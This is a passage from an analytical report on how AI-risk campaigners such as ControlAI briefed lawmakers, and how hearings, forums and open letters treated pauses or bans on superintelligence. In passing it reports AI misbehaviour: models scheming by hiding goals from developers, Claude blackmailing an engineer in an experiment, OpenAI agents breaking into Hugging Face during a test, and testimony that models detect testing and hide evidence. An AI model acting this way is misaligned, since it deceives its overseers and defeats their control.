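He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction and was surprised at how open-minded they were. Some were already worried about an AI like Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films. But their concern rarely led to plans. Many were glad that someone else was thinking about the problem and did not expect their own member of Congress to take it up. People debating whether advocates should speak more plainly mostly overlooked staffers who believed the warning and still did nothing.

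About 10% of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thinks finding those four and starting to build relationships with them probably accounted for most of the trip's impact.

Wasil also warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so their praise means little. A commenter who had tried similar work in Washington was harsher, claiming that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Instead of relying on praise, Wasil looked for people who sent him further questions, showed him drafts or introduced him to colleagues. García Martínez used similar signs, such as an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament.

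Many staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation, but he had none. He had helped write a paper of more than 20 pages when a one-page summary would have been more useful, and he only started bringing one halfway through the trip. He listed loss of control among many threats and rarely made it his main point, which he later regretted. His friendly reception is therefore weak evidence of how staffers would have taken the blunter message that Leahy and Alfour were demanding that year.

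### Why the briefers began with famous names

ControlAI did give the blunt message, but García Martínez chose her opening carefully. She expected that if she began by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker would ask "How so?" She would then have to prove an alarming claim as a stranger from a campaign group.

Instead, she quoted the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and handed over the list of signatories. She explained that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers noticed Bill Gates's name themselves. She could then ask why these people were worried, and her argument answered a question the lawmaker already had.

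A lawmaker with 45 minutes and no technical staff can't judge whether researchers will learn to control superintelligence, but can easily check that Hinton signed the statement. Lawmakers also have to defend their position later, and saying that nice people made a compelling pitch is a weak defence, so García Martínez gave them short explanations they could repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built." Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI model learns from large amounts of data, and its developers can't simply look inside to see what it has learned.

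Other advocates use the same opening. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* offers a four-page handout for congressional offices, whose list of contents starts with who is sounding the alarm and why the reader should listen.

The drawback is that famous signatories lend their authority only to what they signed. A signatory can want to reduce the risk of extinction and still oppose licensing, a pause and a ban. Three signatories were running companies that the regulation would restrict. A lawmaker persuaded by the names will also have little to say when an opponent cites other famous names.

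García Martínez brought a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 79% of the British public supported an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She also brought newspaper articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that they are safe before they are used. To reject this argument, a lawmaker has to claim either that those rules are excessive or that AI is different.

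Engineers know how to test a bridge, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether people could control a superintelligence. A rule requiring proof of safety could therefore become an indefinite ban on the strongest AI systems, though probably few of the people who told YouGov they liked such a rule thought of it that way.

### Recurring doubts and the answers to them

Some parliamentarians suspected that technology executives were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez thought this a fair concern, but answered that Hinton had quit Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good reply to the charge of hype, though these people could be sincere and still be wrong about the risks.

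Others had found AI unimpressive. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". García Martínez gave them concrete examples, especially experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Its researchers found that frontier models could scheme, or pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Some lawmakers assumed that a system has to be conscious or evil to scheme. She explained that it only has to work out that its developer's plan is not the best way to reach its own goal.

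One parliamentarian believed a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and expects most people to see that they do not. She prefers such questions to direct contradiction because the underlying belief often goes unspoken until it blocks the conversation.

The hardest doubt came from people who asked how anyone could expect to manage something as powerful as AI when governments had not even removed videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez replied that this was why governments should act before the technology is released. That is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that governments would succeed at a harder task than the one they had already failed.

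### What "1 in 3" measures

García Martínez reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met later supported ControlAI's campaign publicly, although people had told the group at the start that lawmakers would never sign such a strongly worded statement. This is some evidence against the old fear that anyone who mentions extinction will alienate their audience.

The figure covers only people who accepted a meeting, though, so it excludes any lawmaker who ignored the email because the subject seemed absurd. García Martínez does not say how many people she invited. The introductions probably raise the figure too, since people tend to recommend receptive colleagues. lgonza and the co-author later put the campaign's supporters at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. ControlAI says it approached all British lawmakers, so this percentage is closer to the success rate of asking everyone.

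The statement is also milder than a call for a pause and does not mention halting or slowing development. In the version that lgonza and the co-author quote, signatories first note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called for action on extinction risk, which is true whether or not the signatories agree with them. They then make the bolder claim that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they ask the United Kingdom to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise before it took office, so a Labour MP could sign without asking for anything new.

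### The later totals

ControlAI has since published much larger numbers, which cover different groups of people.

| Source | Period | Briefings | UK supporters | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García Martínez | Late 2024 to May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians | Not given | 1 in 3 |
| Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder | December 2024 to January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 |
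| lgonza | December 2024 to May 2026 | Over 160 UK meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

All 110 supporters are British, but the 200 lawmakers briefed appear to include some from other countries, so dividing 110 by 200 to get 55% probably doesn't confirm the "1 in 2". Miotti reports that ControlAI had briefed about 50 lawmakers in Canada and Germany by January 2026, and ControlAI gives a separate British figure of over 150.

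Some of the supporters were also not among the people ControlAI briefed. The 48.5% success rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, that rate would produce about 78 signatures, so about 47 of the 125 supporters must have signed in some other way. lgonza and the co-author attribute only 5 to 10 of these to emails from the public. They also write that the signatories "came from" the meetings, which is hard to reconcile with their percentage.

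The rise from a third to nearly a half could mean that the pitch improved, that AI was more often in the news, that a long list of existing supporters reassured newcomers, or that some of the early lawmakers signed months after their briefing. The counting rule may also have changed. García Martínez does not say whether she left out people who signed in advance.

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find that it recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, among the fastest rates in the group. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, managed about 45. But this comparison mixes elected and unelected members. ControlAI's 125 supporters include about 46 MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European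 Union, recruited 87 MPs in a single year. ControlAI's result is still impressive for about three parliamentary staff who started with no contacts and an unfamiliar issue. It just looks less exceptional in the chamber that matters most.

### What a controlled test would need

Nobody has run an experiment that separates the effect of a briefing from everything else that might have changed a lawmaker's mind. Briefers could run one by asking a group of lawmakers to sign the same statement and offering meetings to a randomly chosen half immediately and to the other half a year later. Because some people sign without a meeting, the difference in signing rates between the two halves would show how much the briefings added.

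The comparison would have to include everyone who received an offer, even those who ignored it. Suppose 500 lawmakers receive one, 100 accept and 33 sign after the meeting. The success rate among people who met the briefers is 33%, but it is under 7% among everyone invited, and the second number is the one to compare with the other half. (These figures are invented.)

A test comparing briefed and unbriefed lawmakers would need to measure more than signatures, because a lawmaker can sign out of politeness and then forget the issue. Someone independent of the campaign should also count speeches, questions and votes, and survey lawmakers anonymously about their beliefs. The briefers would have to stop asking for introductions during the test, since briefed lawmakers who talk to unbriefed colleagues would make the effect harder to measure. Congress might suit such a test better than Parliament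 because its hundreds of offices operate separately.

A briefer could easily run a smaller experiment by tossing a coin before each meeting to decide whether to open with the list of signatories or with the argument. This fits García Martínez's advice to keep about 80% of a pitch fixed and use the rest to try new things. It would also test her most distinctive piece of advice, which for now is based on her impressions.

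### What peers said in public

Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 are the best public record of what lawmakers took from the briefings. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first, on 8 January, by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (official record, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

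Baroness Ritchie, from Labour, came closest to describing what she had learned, crediting briefings by ControlAI's policy advisers for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Other peers used material that García Martínez recommends, including the 2023 statement, the idea that AI is grown, and Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Baroness Cass left out some of her quotations because peers had already heard them.

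These thanks and echoes confirm that ControlAI's briefings reached the chamber, but they are weaker evidence that the briefings changed anyone's mind. Fairfax had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, long before ControlAI existed. Peers also had other sources. Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, and the House of Lords Library had prepared a more cautious note for the debate. The note reports that experts agree current AI systems can't undermine human control, though some systems have begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need to do so.

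Signatories can also hold quite different opinions. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters. In the debate he asked for a shared definition of artificial general intelligence and better coordination of international standards, but did not call for a ban.

The second debate, on 29 January, was directly about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, said that countries had agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War and chemical weapons in the 1990s. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), ten peers spoke before the minister, and about half supported a moratorium or prohibition. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium the only safe way forward until developers could give machines something like wisdom and love, along with a safe way to shut them down.

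The doubters mostly accepted the danger but questioned whether a moratorium was practical. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He also cited Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks superintelligence is a long way off.

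Lord Markham feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first, because he thought it would be easier to build and hide than a nuclear weapon. The main weakness of this argument, which Lord Goldsmith had already described in the first debate, is that the most advanced AI depends on massive data centres and on specialised chips that few machines in the world can make. A terrorist group would struggle to get either unnoticed. Markham's concern is more plausible for a large state, or if powerful AI comes to need much less computing power.

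Neither minister offered a moratorium. In his reply to the first debate, Lord Leong wanted existing regulators to oversee most AI at the point of use, and thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one bill. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in the second debate and declined to speculate about future legislation. Both pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supports ControlAI's campaign, had already objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator.

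Clement-Jones also told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed its proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. A listener could easily have concluded that these parliamentarians wanted a ban, but the statement they had signed asked for regulation.

### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI has since asked British lawmakers to support a bill prohibiting superintelligence. It drafted the bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government rejected the ban as the wrong approach. The letter is much better evidence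 of support for a prohibition than the earlier statement. But it came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that support can't be attributed to the briefings alone.

In the United States, ControlAI has asked for a global ban from a much earlier stage. It counts more than 100 briefings of members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. Most of these must have been with staff, because lgonza and the co-author counted only 18 members of Congress in about the first nine months, alongside staff from more than 90 offices. About 1.2 full-time-equivalent employees did this work. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers over a similar period, and parliamentary hearings followed.

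Connor Leahy, who in 2023 accused colleagues of hiding how much they wanted AI progress to stop, now directs ControlAI's American campaign, but the campaign is asking for something narrower than a pause on frontier AI. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on AI data centres because it thinks they don't address the extinction risk. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defence.

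In 2023, staffers kept asking Wasil for a draft bill. The campaign's emphasis on American security also fits advice he added when he later reviewed his own interview. He thinks officials in Washington judge proposals mainly by whether they serve American interests, and that they usually respond to a dangerous technology by making sure the United States develops it first. Advocates of restraint therefore have to explain why developing it first would not help. Miotti argues that superintelligence would threaten the security of every American wherever someone built it, because no human could control it.

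ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials in support of a ban. The British results suggest that these messages will persuade far fewer lawmakers than meetings do. Supporters in Britain sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza and a co-author attribute 5 to 10 signatures to them, at most one per thousand emails.

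## Hearings and closed-door expert sessions

Transcripts of public hearings make it much easier to find out what researchers told lawmakers about slowing AI and how the lawmakers replied. Private briefings have no official record, so outsiders learn about them only if an attendee describes them.

In the US Congress, the chair of a committee or subcommittee picks the subject and most of the witnesses, and the other party can usually invite at least one. Each witness submits written testimony and then has about five minutes to summarise it. Members take turns asking questions, also for about five minutes each, and can send more in writing afterwards. The committee eventually publishes the testimony and the transcript.

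The time limit is a serious obstacle, because a member's five minutes include the witnesses' answers. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Seth Moulton asked Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, what an international agreement on AI should cover. Beall began with missiles and autonomous weapons, and time ran out just as he reached superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes another member, Jill Tokuda, raising superintelligence so late in her turn that nobody had time to answer.

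In a closed session, a senator can ask what a language model is without worrying that an opponent will use the footage in an advertisement. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, arranged three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he told colleagues that they must not be "in the dark about how AI works". Antonio Torralba, an MIT professor, was to start with the basics of what AI could and could not do. Closed sessions also keep voters from finding out what the experts claimed, whether anyone challenged them, or what their own senators said in reply.

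### The Senate hearing of July 2023

The three witnesses at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023 were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five of the subcommittee's 11 members as present.

The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said at the start of the session that AI needed its own regulatory agency, and he hoped to use the session to write "real laws, enforceable laws". He was also interested in licensing companies that do high-risk AI development.

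Bengio and Russell had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter four months earlier, but neither called for a pause when a senator asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell wanted an agency and a rule to take AI systems off the market if they behaved in certain unacceptable ways. Bengio wanted as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. Amodei wanted a system of testing and auditing.

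Amodei spent most of his opening remarks on biological weapons. He thought there was a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would provide the knowledge most people lack for making them. He mentioned that autonomous models might one day threaten humanity, but left the details to his written testimony. If biological attacks were the nearer threat, this was a sensible use of his five minutes. But it also encouraged the senators to think about misuse, and a rule against misuse may do nothing to prevent loss of control.

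Russell's *Written Testimony* concentrates on control. It explains that a language model learns by imitating what people write. People write to achieve things, such as selling a product or persuading someone to marry them, so a model may pick up goals too, and nobody has a way to find out what they are. His example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and kept coming back to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes. The example shows that a chatbot can keep returning to a theme, but it is weaker evidence that Sydney had a lasting goal. Russell says only that models may be forming objectives.

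At the hearing, he proposed a compulsory off switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also favored recalls, because a company that might lose its main product would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding how the product works. He estimated that developers were spending about $10 billion a month on advanced AI, which no government agency could match.

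A strict recall rule could have much the same effect as a triggered pause, since developers would have to hold back systems they could not vouch for. But the rule would apply only to systems already on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is closer to the situation Russell's off switch was meant to handle.

Blumenthal brought up a pause himself. "I don't think it's gonna happen," he told the witnesses, comparing AI to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. This is an odd reason for a senator to give, because Congress could have provided the enforcement. He was predicting what companies and his colleagues would do, and none of the witnesses had to defend a pause on its merits.

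Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked in his opening statement, "will Congress actually do anything?" That September, he and Blumenthal published an outline for legislation that included licences for advanced AI, but Congress did not pass it.

### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer and three other senators then held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Lazzaro (2023) criticises the first for inviting only powerful executives, such as Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. This is a slight exaggeration, since union and civil rights leaders also attended. She acknowledges that later sessions included a wider range of informed people.

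Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, submitted a five-page *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) for one of the last forums, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In it, he asks for far more than the July witnesses had. He says that AI systems of the time posed no existential threat, but that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like the existing level of understanding would lead to loss of control, and most likely to human extinction. He thinks researchers could eventually solve alignment, perhaps after several generations of work.

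Bourgon proposed a new federal office to license frontier development. Until it existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency. He also noticed a flaw in the reporting rules that President Biden had just issued. They clearly required companies to report their tests but did not clearly require them to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

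Bourgon proposed that the United States lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Members would deny advanced chips to everyone else. A registry would record where the chips were, who owned them and what they were for. Bourgon also wanted the government to explore moving all frontier hardware into a few monitored data centres, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

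In this report's terms, Bourgon was asking for a superintelligence ban with a condition for ending it, plus the equipment to enforce a pause. The condition is the weakest part, because he does not say who would decide that a scientific consensus existed or how many dissenters would be too many. Senators would probably find his refusal to exempt armed forces the hardest part to accept.

Schumer's office published the statement, so the request was public. The senators' side of the conversation was private, and the statement doesn't show whether anyone asked Bourgon, who wanted to stop superintelligence, a hard question. In May 2024, after the forums, Schumer and his three colleagues published a road map for AI policy. It recommended increasing spending on AI research and development outside defence to at least $32 billion a year, and did not call for a pause.

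### The House and the Canadian Parliament

The House hearing of June 2025 was meant to be about beating China, and it mostly was, but several members raised the risk of losing control of AI with little prompting. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, replied that publishing such research was a reason for reassurance, but Dunn said he was "not sure I feel a lot better."

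Another member asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Clark said that Anthropic had not seen a trade-off so far, and compared safety research to airbags and seat belts, which helped sell more cars. A year later his company was calling for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Clark was talking about the models of 2025, so he did not contradict himself, but a legislator who relied on his answer would have had little reason to consider a slowdown. Mowshowitz complains that Clark said many helpful things but backed away whenever he had a chance to explain how serious the situation was.

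Beall was blunter, describing two races: an ordinary contest with China for wealth and military power, and a race to superintelligence that everyone might lose. He wanted to keep competing in the first while holding narrow talks with China about the second.

ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all supplied witnesses for Canadian parliamentary hearings after ControlAI held private briefings in Canada. The timing suggests that private briefings can lead to invitations to testify publicly, though Canadian members could have called the same people anyway. All three organisations want to prevent or prohibit superintelligence, a side of the debate that the Senate had mostly heard from behind closed doors.

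Unlike congressional committees, Canadian House of Commons committees can also ask the government to respond to their reports within 120 days. If a committee recommended limits on superintelligence, ministers would have to take a position, even if it was the same one British ministers took in the House of Lords.

### The House roundtable of April 2026

In April 2026, an Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The panel included executives, academics and policy specialists. Anthropic had just restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and many members were worried about it.

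AP reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether any panelist believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill people, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Beall, testifying to Congress again, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if lawmakers ignored key national security concerns.

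Neither answer offered Crane a way to slow down, though the question practically invited one. Bourgon or Kokotajlo would probably have proposed one if either had been on the panel. A chair can decide much of a hearing's outcome by choosing the witnesses.

The discussion also covered chatbots in federal offices, pornographic deepfakes, the war with Iran and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI businesses. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not trust Congress to adopt common-sense rules and imagined looking back in ten years with "the house on fire".

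### The private briefing of September 2026

Bernie Sanders chose the speakers for a briefing on 16 September 2026, which made its audience much more likely to hear a request to slow down. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wrote to every senator, citing the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and promised an hour with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The speakers were very different from those at the first Insight Forum. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

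Hinton attended. Asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays an NBC report. He told journalists afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and said, "We need to slow down." He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". The one-year figure is his judgement rather than a calculation, and he supported it mainly by saying that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years.

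There is less evidence that the other two speakers attended. Tegmark probably did, since he talked to Fox News Digital a few days later about a bipartisan Senate briefing. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that Tegmark thought concern was finally breaking through in Washington. The only evidence that Cotra attended is the announcement.

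The bipartisan label was also an overstatement. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator in the room, according to NBC reporting cited by Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The session produced no minutes or sworn testimony. Sanders said afterwards that members of Congress felt a growing sense of urgency. Representative Ted Lieu described the recent events as a science fiction story that had actually happened and insisted that people should control AI, not the reverse, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. Both men had already been working on AI legislation, so their reactions don't show that Hinton changed any minds.

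A week later, Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The briefing may have won the bill some attention, but Sanders had been promoting a pause on AI development well before he invited Hinton.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September, a Homeland Security subcommittee now chaired by Hawley held a public hearing on attacks by AI agents. Altman declined Hawley's invitation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), so the senators discussed OpenAI's conduct with other people. OpenAI's answers to 16 written questions about the break-in were not due until the next day, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

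Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, put the chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said that engineers now resemble managers of AI workers, but would become more like a board of directors that depends on the workers' own reports. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives three reasons the engineers might not notice a problem. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

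Kokotajlo asked for a slowdown in AI research and development, which takes up around half of the computing power at both OpenAI and Anthropic, by recent estimates. He suggested cutting this to something like 10% and using the rest for customers and safety research. He wanted the government to step in because Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed pacing without doing much of it. If they were serious, he said, progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would visibly slow.

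This request is more practical than asking for AI development to "slow down", because an auditor could in principle measure how a company uses its computers. However, a percentage limit allows more computing as a company grows. If a company doubled its total computing power every year, 10% of the new total would match today's 50% in a little over two years. (The growth rate is hypothetical, but these companies are expanding quickly.) Companies could also relabel research as safety work. A lasting limit would need an absolute cap and somebody to decide what counts as research.

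Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Kokotajlo agreed and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and given it just six days on site.

Hawley was more interested in who should pay. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. He planned a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and was tired of executives who talked about the end of the world while avoiding blame. According to a viewer's comment under Kokotajlo's post, Kokotajlo thought liability was necessary but not enough, because the rewards for being first are huge and penalties arrive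 long after the harm. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction, the outcome that worries Kokotajlo most, because nobody would be left to sue.

Hawley firmly rejected an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together. Alaga and Schuett had identified antitrust law as the main legal concern for a coordinated pause, so his position is an obstacle for companies hoping to arrange one among themselves. It does not rule out a law ordering all of them to stop, because such a law would not depend on a private agreement.

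The senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, emphasised AI's potential uses. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### The New York City Council hearing

Five days later, the New York City Council questioned the companies under oath. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite receiving a subpoena, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports. The companies mostly sent policy staff, though Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous capabilities in its models.

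Menin asked them to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, didn't know, and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%. Dugan quotes her in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* as saying, "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called the companies' answers "troubling at best".

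Menin could have followed up better on Dwyer's reply by asking what evidence would make OpenAI stop. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and the company cannot say whether the chance is below 1%, it needs some other reason to keep going. That question concerns a triggered pause, and a sworn answer would have been useful to other legislatures.

The former employees spoke directly. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Kokotajlo again asked for slower development of the leading models. When Menin raised competition with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, replied that the United States was also building an adversary at home, in the form of AI that does not share human goals. Turner accepted that national security comes first but added AI to the list of threats, which may persuade officials more than telling them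 not to worry about China.

The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run off switch. A city can collect testimony and embarrass a company, but it would struggle to stop a training run in another state. The hearing is therefore more valuable for its sworn statements than as a step towards a pause.

### How the questions changed

In 2023, senators treated loss of control as a future possibility. Blumenthal said a model spreading like a virus "seems a bit like science fiction", and asked whether countermeasures were "within our reach as human beings". Much of the questioning was about where companies make their chips and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. In September 2026, the senators were asking about a break-in that had already happened. On liability, Hawley asked, "Why shouldn't we just say it's a standard doctrine of American law?"

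Senators also paid more attention to the idea of a slowdown. In 2023, Blumenthal dismissed a pause in a few sentences, and the witnesses did not press the point. Three years later, a witness made a specific request for a slowdown, and senators argued about the consequences. This is progress for people who want a pause, even though the argument ended, as it often does, on the subject of China.

These sessions may overstate how much anybody learned. They had different chairs, subjects and witnesses, and a hearing called "Rogue AI" was bound to include questions about rogue AI. Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who can be compared across the three years, barely changed their remedies. Hawley's priority in 2023 was letting Americans sue AI companies, and in 2026 he still wanted liability. Blumenthal called voluntary commitments unenforceable in 2023 and made the same complaint in 2026 about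 the White House's "morally binding" pledge. They seem to have used the break-in as a new argument for policies they already liked.

Nathaniel Moran is a more encouraging case. In a question at the 2025 hearing, he said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and a year later he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. His question shows that he understood recursive self-improvement before the break-in, but not where he learned about it.

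### Were politicians hearing from a researcher for the first time?

Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said Coxon's resignation was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". The Wall Street Journal reported the remark in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

The claim is false if it means that researchers had not previously warned Congress. Bengio and Russell warned Congress under oath in 2023, and Bourgon did so in writing. Schumer had invited all 100 senators to hear Torralba before any of these warnings.

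The claim that most politicians have not heard from a researcher is harder to refute. Congress has 535 voting members, so at least 268 would need to have heard from one. Five senators are listed as present at the July 2023 subcommittee hearing, and ControlAI's early briefings in Washington reached only 18 members. More than 60 senators attended the first Insight Forum, but executives dominated it. An invitation also doesn't show that a senator attended. Kennedy, for example, belonged to the subcommittee but is not listed as present. Torralba spoke about how AI works rather than whether to stop it.

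Silverman could therefore be right about most individual members, particularly in the House, if he meant a personal warning about losing control. He gave no count, and one would be almost impossible to produce because of the closed sessions. His wording is also loose, because the politicians he was describing had mostly encountered Coxon through a viral post, and that public resignation reached them faster than three years of testimony had.

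## Open letters, protests and polls

Legislators can skip a briefing or a hearing more easily than they can ignore a subject that is in the newspapers and that constituents keep raising, and organisers of public appeals count on this. Signatures from respected people suggest that a worry is not a fringe one. Press coverage lets legislators raise the subject with less risk of looking eccentric. Polls give them some reason to think that voters will approve.

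García Martínez used all of these in her briefings. She thinks parliamentarians are more likely to take up an issue that their constituents care about, though some pay more attention to polls than others do. So an open letter can still be useful years after journalists lose interest in it, because people can hand it to parliamentarians in meetings.

The process can also fail at any point. People sign texts they only partly agree with, and voters who want AI development to slow down may still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

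### Three texts and what they asked for

| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of May 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Request | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Who must act | AI companies, or governments if the companies do not | Not specified | Not specified |
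| End | After at least six months | None | Not before broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Early signatures | Over 1,100 | Over 350 | Over 50,000 |
| Well-known names | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton | Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |

The early counts come from Fortune (2023) for the letter, Goudarzi (2023) for the one-sentence statement and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for the statement on superintelligence.

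The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a public, verifiable six-month pause covering every key developer. Companies would use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A legislator who thought the pause was hopeless could still have taken up any of these other measures.

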